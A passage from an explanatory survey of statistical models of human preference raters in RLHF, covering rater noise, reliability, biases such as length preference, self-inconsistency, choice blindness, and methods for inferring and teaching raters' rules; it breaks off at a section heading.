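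A rater's choices can't determine the absolute size of β, the rationality parameter, because the formula only contains β multiplied by the gap. A rater with a β of 2 and a gap of 1 behaves exactly like a rater with a β of 1 and a gap of 2. Freedman and colleagues instead compare raters' β values by giving different raters the same pair many times. If one rater picks the better output 62% of the time and another 82%, their log odds are about 0.5 and 1.5, so the second rater's β is about three times as large, whatever the gap is.

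Repeated comparisons offer a rough test of whether mistakes depend on the gap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If a rater decides independently each time and picks the favoured answer with probability p, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under that assumption, the agreement rates correspond to a p of 80% overall, 85% for the "much better" pairs and 71% for the "slightly better" pairs.

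Lapses alone would have produced the same agreement in both groups, so the pattern fits Boltzmann choice. But the percentages imply that the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the 15-point difference between them could easily be chance.

### Raters who differ from one another

Both formulas can have a separate parameter for each rater. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets out both versions for preference labels, as two ways of describing how committed a rater is. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, takes the lapse route. Rater s follows the scores with chance $\eta_s$ and the reversed scores otherwise:

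$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\eta_s\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+(1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

A rater with an $\eta_s$ of one half is guessing. Above one half, the model is equivalent to Boltzmann choice with a personal lapse rate of $2(1-\eta_s)$, so an $\eta_s$ of 0.95 gives the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The other approach keeps Boltzmann choice and gives each rater a personal rationality, $\beta_s$.

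*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared these models on two sets of human judgements. In one, 4,091 online workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The researchers fitted each model to the judgements and checked how many pairs its scores put in the right order, according to the people's real ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

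| Model | What it adds to Bradley-Terry | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | nothing | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | a lapse rate per rater | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Boltzmann | a rationality per rater | 79.2% | 69.6% |
| FactorBT | sensitivity to irrelevant features | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| BARP | a bias for or against groups of items | 79.1% | 68.2% |

On the faces, no model beats plain Bradley-Terry by more than about 0.2 points. The faces are an unfair test of lapses, though, because the data's collectors had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap, where lapses are easiest to see. On the passages, a separate lapse rate for each rater adds 2 points, and a separate rationality parameter for each rater adds 1.6. The difference between the two is too small to tell which describes people better.

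Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, so random error in its score should be fairly small, but every model still got about a fifth of the pairs wrong. Some of the people in those pairs must have been close in age. Others probably look older than they are to nearly everyone, which causes a systematic error that all the raters share and that measuring each rater's reliability cannot remove.

The extra parameters help more with raters who aren't trying. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the faces data, until they made up 44% of the workers, the models with a reliability for each rater degraded much less than plain Bradley-Terry. But the researchers chose how the spammers behaved. The parameters seem to protect well against bad workers, but there is less evidence that they describe how ordinary workers differ.

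Ignoring differences between raters also distorts the scores in a way that more data can't fix. Suppose half the raters have a β of 1 and the other half a β of 3. At a gap of 0.5, they choose the better output 72% of the time on average, like a single rater with a β of 1.9. At a gap of 2, they choose it 94% of the time, like one with a β of 1.4, so no single β fits both gaps. Freedman and colleagues cite a general proof of this, and note that well-known RLHF projects assumed a single kind of rater even though their raters and researchers disagreed in 23% to 37% of cases.

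### Reliability without scores

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 does without scores altogether. Every comparison has one hidden true label, and every rater has a table of chances:

$$C^{(s)}_{tk}=P(\text{rater } s \text{ records } k \mid \text{the true label is } t)$$

For preference labels, t and k can each be "A is better", "tie" or "B is better". The fitting algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each rater was right. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and guess the labels again, repeating both steps until nothing changes. Suppose there are no ties and both outputs are equally likely to be better. Two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. A wins the vote, but the odds that it is better are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 0.25, which is a 20% chance.

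Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted this model to two sets of labels on chatbot answers. They define a rater's reliability as the chance of recording the true label, averaged over the three cases. Mean reliability was 0.646 for the 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Nearly all the raters below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each of six label positions as one rater, and reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

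A rater who ignored the answers would average 0.33, and one who always knew which answer was better but never recorded a tie would score only 0.67. The MultiPref average could therefore reflect a reluctance to call ties as much as bad judgement. After weighting the votes, the algorithm labelled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple pooling.

Huang and colleagues then used DPO to train chatbots on the reweighted labels. One model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. For the model that improved, dropping the comparisons on which raters had reported the least confidence gave 45.2%, about half the gain. The raters' confidence reports therefore held a good part of the same information as the reweighting, and collecting them took one extra question.

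The "true" label here is whichever one best explains the votes, assuming that raters err independently of one another. If most raters prefer the longer answer because it is longer, the model labels it as better and gives less weight to the few raters who read closely, because their disagreement with the majority makes them look unreliable.

### Hard comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model also gives a rater the same chance of error on every comparison with the same true label. GLAD, a model of labels, abilities and difficulties, drops that assumption:

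$$P(\text{rater } s \text{ labels comparison } i \text{ correctly})=\sigma(a_s\,d_i)$$

where $a_s$ is the rater's ability and $d_i$ is how easy the comparison is. An ability of 1 on a comparison with an easiness of 0.5 gives 62%, and an ability of 3 gives 82%. Those are the Boltzmann figures again, because Boltzmann choice is GLAD with easiness equal to the score gap.

The difference between Boltzmann choice and GLAD matters for the comparisons that most need better labels. Under Boltzmann choice, a comparison is hard only if the two outputs are nearly equally good. GLAD also covers comparisons that are hard because few raters will find the decisive flaw, such as an error in step 40 of a proof. A reward model trained on the raters' split votes would learn to score the two proofs about equally. GLAD seems more realistic here, but it needs several labels on each comparison, which most open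 datasets lack. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD for labels made by AI models, which have their own patterns of error, so its recommendation isn't evidence that GLAD fits human raters.

It is hard to measure how careful a rater is when the comparisons are close. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how often a rater would agree with an expert who checks the labels. If 60% of people prefer A, and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing A, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, while a rater who chooses at random agrees 50% of the time. If both figures are 90%, the attentive rater agrees 82% of the time. For three of the four preference datasets examined, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to judge one rater's care with reasonable confidence, even in the best case.

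### Habits

A habit such as choosing the longer or the more assertive answer needs a term of its own, and it can enter the formula in two ways. In FactorBT, a rater sometimes judges by the scores and sometimes by irrelevant features alone:

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=g_s\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+(1-g_s)\,\sigma(b_s\cdot x)$$

Here x lists the irrelevant features (such as which item was on the left of the screen), $b_s$ is how strongly each one sways rater s, and $g_s$ is how often the rater judges by the scores. BARP instead adds the bias to the score gap, so the rater weighs quality and bias together in every comparison.

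The toy raters in the first section, half of whom chose by length alone, fit FactorBT, although an additive formula also matched their choices in two comparisons perfectly. The two formulas make different predictions when the shorter answer is much better. If the quality gap triples, the additive formula predicts that 80% of labels will go to the shorter answer. FactorBT predicts only 49%, because half the labels still come from raters who consider only length.

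A rater who weighs length too heavily needs examples that correct the weight, while one who isn't reading needs a reason to read, so a teacher would want to know which problem a rater has. The data on faces and passages can't show this for raters of AI outputs, because neither dataset contains any AI outputs. They also give no estimate of how strongly raters favour length or an assertive tone.

We cannot tell from a model's fit whether a rater's preference for longer responses is an error or a value the rater holds. FactorBT treats a feature as a source of error only because the modeller has declared it irrelevant. That assumption is safe for a response's position on the screen but not for its length.

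### Raters who contradict themselves

All these models assume that a rater has settled scores and reports them with some noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters have no settled scores on many questions. They looked for cases where the same person had rated near-identical material twice on a scale of 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

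In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a set of instructions for overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase.

Comparisons may be steadier than these ratings, since a person who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to the same alternative both times. But the comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only 68% agreement.

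*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes using self-agreement to monitor raters. A rater who is attentive with chance η, and who even then wavers with strength δ, gives the same label twice with chance

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The paper expects δ to be small. At 68% agreement, η(1 − δ) is 0.36, so if δ were zero, those ten people would have been attentive in little more than a third of their comparisons. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since a second answer of "about the same" didn't count as agreement. It seems more likely that attentive people waver a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks. The formula can't separate inattention from wavering, because it depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A company that docked pay for low self-agreement would therefore be punishing people for honest uncertainty.

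Self-agreement does not show that a rater is right either, since someone who always picks the longer answer agrees with himself every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about a rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative".

Less consistent raters may also be biased in one direction, which none of the usual noise terms would produce. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this could come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict raters would then look more consistent even if their judgement were no steadier.

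The scores themselves can also drift over time, which a single retest can't distinguish from noise. If people merely waver, they should agree with themselves as often after a month as after an hour, whereas drift makes that agreement fall as the interval grows. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study of political opinion in which many people's answers months apart were close to unrelated. Judgements of chatbot answers may not be that unstable, but finding out would take retests at several intervals.

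### Choosing between sequences of actions

When raters compare two stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot at work, the labelling model must also specify what quantity the raters add up over each stretch. Three candidates are in use, and each replaces the score in the Boltzmann formula. V(s) is the total reward an ideal agent could expect to collect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total it could expect if it first took action a in that situation.

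- Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the stretch.
- Change in expected return adds V at the end of the stretch and subtracts V at its start.
- Regret is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the actions taken, or how much each action cost compared with the best one available. Raters prefer less of it.

Suppose a delivery van starts five moves from its destination and each move scores −1. Two moves towards the destination and two moves away both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will be indifferent between them. Under the regret model, the two moves towards the destination have a regret of 0 because they are on the shortest route. The two moves away have a regret of 4 because they leave the van seven moves from its destination, making the trip nine moves instead of five. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will choose the moves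 towards the destination 98% of the time.

Regret and change in expected return differ only when luck affects the outcome. If a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a 1% chance of paying 50, someone who buys it and wins has gained 49 points by either partial return or change in expected return. By regret, buying was a 0.5-point mistake whether or not the ticket won, and 62% of raters should prefer the person who kept the money.

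Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared regret and partial return as models of human preference. They taught online workers the rules of a delivery game, in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and let them practise. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After dropping people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip.

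Regret clearly fits people's choices better than partial return does, but neither model predicts them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 is what a model would get by giving 57% probability to every choice people made, and partial return's loss of 0.62 corresponds to 54%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because workers could answer "same", and no model of this kind can do better on those answers than giving each clip 50%. Better evidence for regret is that among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, the values of the clips' start and end points still influenced the choice.

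The gain carried over to learning when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-ideal driving more often, although the difference wasn't statistically clear at the smallest size. With several hundred preferences or more, both models always led to near-ideal driving. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that when people choose by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the developer learns how good each action is relative to the best one, rather than the reward itself.

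The delivery game involved no chance, so regret and change in expected return made identical predictions, and the experiment can't show which fits raters better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* therefore reports that both fit better than partial return. The distinction between regret and partial return matters less for chatbots than for robots. Knox and colleagues show that regret reduces to partial return when two sequences start from the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one request meet these conditions, but two half-finished attempts at a programming task don't. To judge those attempts by regret, a rater has to know what the best next step would have been, and many raters won't know.

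### Why a less rational rater can be more informative

Raters' mistakes can be useful. Freedman and colleagues study the Hidden Utility Bandit, a setting in which an AI system must choose between options whose value it can't see. At each step, it either takes an option or gives up some reward to ask one of several teachers which of two items is better. In their main example, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors, whose rationality levels are 0, 0.01 and 50. Sometimes it learns more from the professor with a rationality of 0.01 than from the one with a rationality of 50.

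This is because a rater's error rate depends on the size of the gap. Suppose one type of paper is known to be better, and the system must estimate whether the gap is 2 points or 6. The professor with a β of 50 picks the better type essentially every time, whichever it is. A professor with a β of 0.3 would pick it 65% of the time if the gap were 2 and 86% of the time if it were 6, so a few dozen answers would be enough to distinguish the two. But too much noise makes the difference hard to detect. With a β of 0.01, the rates are 50.5% and 51.5%, and it would take about 10,000 answers about that pair alone to tell them apart.

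The result depends on raters following the Boltzmann choice model, with a known β and the same values. Random lapses are equally common whether the difference in quality between two answers is large or small, so they can't be used to estimate that difference. A habit such as favoring long answers is worse, because raters who choose a bad answer for its length make it seem closer in quality to the good one. A developer who needs only a ranking is still better off with the most rational rater available.

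In simulations on 20 versions of the conference problem, an algorithm that chose which teacher to ask, and when, learned the hidden values much more accurately than one that asked teachers at random. All the teachers were simulated Boltzmann raters, so the result shows that the method can work when raters fit that model, but not whether real raters' errors are informative. If they are, raters who become more consistent through teaching will produce more lopsided labels, and a reward model trained on these together with older labels will fit the change as larger gaps in quality.

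### From a labelling model to a learner model

A labelling model can describe a rater before a lesson and again after it without explaining how the rater got from one state to the other. Predicting the next label during teaching takes two pieces:

$$P(A\text{ chosen next})=\sum_h P(A\text{ chosen}\mid h)\;P(h\mid \text{examples so far})$$

The first factor is the labelling model, which gives the probability of each choice under hypothesis h, and the second is the learner model. Labels collected without feedback provide evidence only about the labelling model.

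The β estimated from a rater's labels is not an estimate of α in STRICT's learner model, even though that model contains the Bradley-Terry formula. β measures how steadily a rater follows their current judgement, while α measures how heavily a contradiction counts against a rule, so a rater who follows a rule steadily may also be slow to abandon it. For example, suppose two raters who each choose the longer answer 80% of the time see a comparison in which the shorter answer was correct. One might give up on length while the other treats the case as an exception, and nothing in their earlier labels could have predicted the difference.

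To fit a learner model, researchers would need labels from the same identified person just before and just after each piece of feedback, on comparisons where the rules that person is likely to be using give different labels. They would also need repeated comparisons with no feedback in between, to measure how often labels change anyway. If the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are typical, about a third of labels change over three days without any teaching. So if 40% of a rater's labels changed after a lesson, the lesson would explain few of those changes. A comparison group that labels everything twice and gets no lesson would provide the baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues would also add reworded items and random ordering, to detect raters who respond to wording or position.

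One rater's data won't be enough to measure the effect of a lesson. If a rater labels 50 comparisons before the lesson and 50 different ones after it, and goes from 70% correct to 80%, the margin of error on that 10-point gain is about 17 points. With 20 raters, the margin falls to about 4 points, but only for the average gain across raters. A teacher who adapts to individuals would need far more labels from each.

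Existing preference data mostly lack this information. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each label, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person. Knox and colleagues taught their workers with practice games built around one or two ideas each, but collected preferences only afterwards.

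## Finding out which rules raters use

A teacher has to know which rules raters use before correcting them. As the invented example with a missing fifth rule showed, a rule absent from the teacher's list can become more common during teaching. Researchers have built lists of rules from people's labels on a shared set of items, from the known attributes of those items, from large preference datasets, and from the reasons that raters give. Different rules often produce the same labels, whichever source is used.

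### When two rules give the same labels

Suppose one rater chooses the longer answer and another chooses the answer that covers more of the question. Longer answers usually cover more, so the two rules might agree on 90% of comparisons. Only the other 10%, the diagnostic comparisons, can show which of the two rules a rater uses. Ten random comparisons have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no diagnostic ones, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. If the rater never makes a mistake in applying the rule, one diagnostic comparison is enough to identify it.

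Raters don't always follow their own rule. If a rater follows it 80% of the time, each label on a diagnostic comparison favours one rule over the other by only 4 to 1. A teacher who starts with even odds and waits until one rule leads by three labels ends up with odds of 64 to 1 for that rule. This takes about five diagnostic comparisons on average, or nearly 50 random ones, so it is worth searching for diagnostic comparisons or writing them, such as one that includes a long answer that misses half the question.

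Distinguishing a rater's real rule from a correlated one matters more for teaching than for predicting labels. If the real rule is coverage, "longer" still predicts 74% of the rater's labels, compared with 80% for coverage. But a teacher who concludes that this rater likes length will show examples in which a short, complete answer beats a long, rambling one. The rater already labels those examples correctly, so they don't learn anything from them.

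### A map drawn from workers' labels

Singla and colleagues needed a list of wrong rules for telling butterflies from moths, so they had 60 online workers label 160 images. They analyzed the labels with software based on a method that Welinder and colleagues published in 2010. It treats each image as a point on a two-dimensional map and each worker as a straight line across it, with the images on one side of the line labelled "butterfly". The software estimates both the points and the lines by searching for the combination that best explains all the labels.

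Researchers can infer which rules raters use from where the raters disagree. Peacock butterflies and caterpillar moths are easy to tell apart, while tiger moths and ringlet butterflies are hard. If the workers who call tiger moths butterflies also tend to call ringlets moths, one tilted line dividing moths from butterflies can explain both mistakes. Welinder and colleagues call such shared patterns "schools of thought". Singla and colleagues found that some workers were more likely than others to mistake certain moths for butterflies, or the reverse.

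The method has to estimate 500 numbers, two coordinates for each image and three numbers for each line. If every worker labelled every image, there were 9,600 labels to estimate them from. The method depends on seeing who disagrees with whom about the same item, so it wouldn't work on most open preference datasets, which have only one label per comparison. A developer could still collect enough labels for a small teaching set, and wouldn't need a map for the comparisons that raters label afterwards.

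The map's axes have no names. The map shows which images a worker groups together, but not whether the worker was looking at the wings or the antennae, so a teacher can use it to pick examples but not to write explanations. A worker's real rule may also need more than two dimensions or a curved line. STRICT's list included only the target and 15 of the 60 workers' lines, which the researchers chose at random. If six of the 60 workers had shared a rule, the sample would have missed it 16% of the time. Singla and colleagues judged the list by how well teaching with it worked, which doesn't show that any worker used the rule that the software drew as their line.

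### Rules built from known attributes

Singla and colleagues wrote the list of rules for a woodpecker task without asking which birds people confused. Workers had to tell the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker from two more common species. The images came from a public collection in which other online workers had marked 312 attributes, such as a striped back. The researchers kept the 13 attributes that varied most between woodpecker species. Each rule is linear and gives every attribute a weight of +1 (counts towards red-cockaded), −1 (counts against) or 0 (ignored).

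The researchers assumed that people attend to only a few attributes, so they listed all 26 rules that use one attribute and all 312 that use two. They also added the target rule, which uses three (a solid breast, a solid belly and a red crown all count against), for a total of 339. Including every rule with three attributes would have added 2,288.

Every rule on this list can be put into words, so a teacher could explain what is wrong with it. But many are probably rules that nobody uses, and some are almost impossible to tell apart. For example, a black forehead appears on 91% of red-cockaded woodpeckers, 96% of downy ones and no red-bellied ones, while a black crown appears on 98%, 96% and none. The rules "black forehead" and "black crown" must therefore agree on more than 90% of images. Finding one rule among 339 takes at least nine labels, even with perfectly chosen images and a worker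 who never makes mistakes.

The same approach would work for AI outputs if someone marked each answer for attributes such as length, tone and formatting. The list could then include only rules about the marked attributes.

### Rules extracted from preference datasets

A language model can propose the attributes instead. In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a written list of principles and have it label comparisons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the labels and work back to the list:

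1. A language model reads a comparison and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to every comparison and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by how many more labels they get right than wrong.

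Findeis and colleagues then gave the list to a language model and counted how often its choices matched labels that weren't used to make the list. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons each judged by four people, the list brought no improvement because GPT-4o already agreed strongly with people without it. High agreement was therefore poor evidence that the list had captured anything, so the researchers reversed all the labels and repeated the exercise, with 65 comparisons for making the list and 65 for testing it. Agreement with the reversed labels was 27% without the list and 66% with it, which shows that the method can find rules that the language model doesn't share.

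It is harder to check whether the method finds the right rules, because nobody knows the true rules behind real labels. So the researchers also made up 30 comparisons from three known rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method's lists often came close to these rules, but real raters' rules overlap much more.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between the answers before they look at the labels. They turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four per comparison. A language model reads five comparisons in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". The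 researchers keep the phrase only if a second model, working from the phrase alone, tends to identify which answer has the feature in other comparisons. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, for answers of equal length.

This order helps a teacher because labels can't reveal a rule about a feature on which the answers never differ. The answers in PRISM come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and these differ more in topic. Raters might have strong views about environmental advice that their PRISM labels would hardly show.

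The features predict labels moderately well, scoring 0.672 on average across seven datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model scores 0.766. Movva and colleagues also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* did. One was a dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. A refusal lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the answer that wins instead is often harmful.

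But a feature that predicts labels may not be the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that stress sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the raters were probably just choosing relevant answers. Examples meant to correct a bias against the environment would then target a rule the raters didn't hold. Findeis and colleagues warn that their own method has the same limitation, because several lists of rules may fit the labels equally well and a good fit doesn't prove that raters used a particular list.

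A list of rules from one dataset may not suit another. Users of Chatbot Arena favour an informal tone, while raters in PRISM dislike it. The datasets differ in their raters, requests and answers, so the labels don't show which of these explains the difference in preference.

### A crowd's rule and one rater's rule

Findeis and colleagues report that "select the response that is overly lengthy" gives the right label for 57% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons to which it applies. This could be because every user leans slightly towards longer answers, or because 14% of users always choose the longer answer and the other 86% ignore length. In the second case, only the 14% need a lesson about length, and they need a thorough one.

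Ten labels from each person would distinguish well between someone who always picks the longer answer and someone who picks it 57% of the time. The first person would pick the longer answer all ten times, while the second would have only a 0.4% chance of doing so. Detecting subtler differences takes more labels, and any such comparison requires a dataset that records who made each label.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote lists of rules for two Chatbot Arena users, who had given 9 and 12 labels. A language model reproduced each user's labels better with that user's list than with no list, but did poorly when given the other user's list. There were too few labels to hold any back for a test, and a good fit to so few is weak evidence. A rule unrelated to a person's taste will match at least eight of nine labels about 2% of the time, so a search through 100 such rules should find about two that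 do.

Better evidence of individual rules comes from Community Alignment, which identifies its raters. Most of them prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. For each of the more active raters, they then estimated a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 of the rater's conversations and tested it on the rater's other conversations. Predictions improved slightly, by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, those in which the feature was strongest helped more than random ones, so looking for diagnostic comparisons also helps with real labels.

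*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studied raters who explained their labels on pairs of sentences. Each rater's patterns in labels and explanations were weak on any single item but became stable over many items. The evidence covers four raters in each of two datasets. The method also needs a long history from each rater, so it can't help with new raters.

### Asking raters for their reasons

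Raters may misreport the rules they use, so asking them would be quicker but may be unreliable. The classic evidence is a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

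In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty online raters each judged 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For four of the 20, the page that asked raters to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". The raters objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was itself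 a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 9% probably understates how many swaps raters noticed. Two language models read the written reasons and counted a detection only if the rater explicitly said the answer was the wrong one. Afterwards, nine raters who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils, likewise found that many people who seem to miss the swap do notice it. Paid raters may also see little to gain from complaining.

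Detection rates depend heavily on the task and on how researchers count detections. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that participants in an experiment on identifying people detected 19% of manipulations immediately, or 61% including later reports. Wu's comparisons were also hard to judge, since the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. They would probably have noticed more swaps if the answers had differed more clearly.

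Wu's experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, so a fluent reason doesn't prove which rule someone used. It doesn't show how often people are wrong about choices they did make. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* tested that more directly, and the results were more encouraging. Participants chose between options with several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

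The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Nobody thinks of position as a quality of stockings, so nobody reports it, but people can say roughly how much a listed attribute mattered to them. If so, a teacher should ask raters how much weight they give to accuracy, length and tone, rather than ask an open question, and should check the labels for position effects. Raters' reports may be less accurate than reports in controlled experiments, because the attributes of an AI answer are less clear-cut.

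Raters' written reasons for real preference labels often mention differences that exist between the answers. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 explanations with the features of the answers. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the four features on which the two answers differed most clearly, compared with 33% for four features on which they didn't differ. But the differences raters mention may not be the ones that decided their choice. A rater who chose an answer for its length could truthfully write that it had more detail about hotels.

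Raters' reasons, when accurate, can distinguish between rules that fit every label in the dataset equally well. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape, which implies that its weight doesn't matter to them. If the chosen mushroom happened to be heavier, the label alone would also fit a preference for heavy mushrooms. Reasons are therefore a good source of candidate rules, which the teacher can test on the rater's choices. But asking for reasons can affect those choices. Wu cites a study in which false feedback about which face people had chosen influenced their later choices.

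### Testing a rule with edited comparisons

Labels the teacher has held back can show whether a rule predicts a rater's choices, but a wrong rule can also predict well, as the 74% for "longer" illustrates. A better test changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the comparison were the model's rewrites. For each feature, the researchers collected three people's judgements on each of 100 such comparisons.

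Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 ordinary comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the edited comparisons, lists correlated substantially more strongly with people's choices than in the training data, while jargon correlated less strongly. People seem to like lists, but jargon may win in ordinary data partly because it comes with other things they like. This isn't conclusive, because different people judged the two sets, and the researchers suggest that a feature is easier to notice when nothing else changes.

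The study also shows why a teacher shouldn't infer raters' rules from a reward model. On the edited comparisons, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, meaning people mildly disliked them. The average correlation with the choices of a reward model trained on the ordinary data was +0.36.

For four of the five features, each participant could judge at most three comparisons, so the results describe the group rather than individual raters. To test whether a rater favors longer responses, a teacher could show them 20 edited comparisons and flag them if they pick the longer version at least 15 times. This would catch 80% of raters who choose the longer version four times in five, and wrongly flag 2% of those who don't care about length. Testing all five features this way would take 100 comparisons per rater. The teacher couldn't give feedback during the test,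 because feedback would teach the rater.

Even then, a flagged rater may not need correcting. Someone who uses length only to break ties will pick the longer version when nothing else differs, which does no harm. To find out whether a rater puts length above accuracy, the teacher has to put an error in the longer version. A rater who still picks that version may have overvalued length or missed the error, so the teacher also needs comparisons in which both versions are the same length and one has the same kind of error. The table gives the expected choices of three raters who all favor longer versions.

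| Edited comparison | Breaks ties by length | Puts length before accuracy | Misses the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version longer, both correct | longer | longer | longer |
| Equal length, one has an error | correct | correct | either |
| Longer version has the error | correct | longer | longer |

Examples about length could correct only the rule used by the rater in the middle column. The rater in the last column needs to learn how to find errors.

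## Experiments that teach people to classify with chosen examples

Singla and colleagues tested STRICT on people they hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Trials like theirs can measure how much better taught workers do than untaught ones, and how much of that gain comes from choosing the examples instead of using the same number of random ones. If untaught workers scored 60%, workers taught with random examples 75%, and workers taught with chosen examples 80%, then random examples would be enough for 15 of the 20 points gained, and choosing the examples would add the other 5.

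### STRICT against random examples

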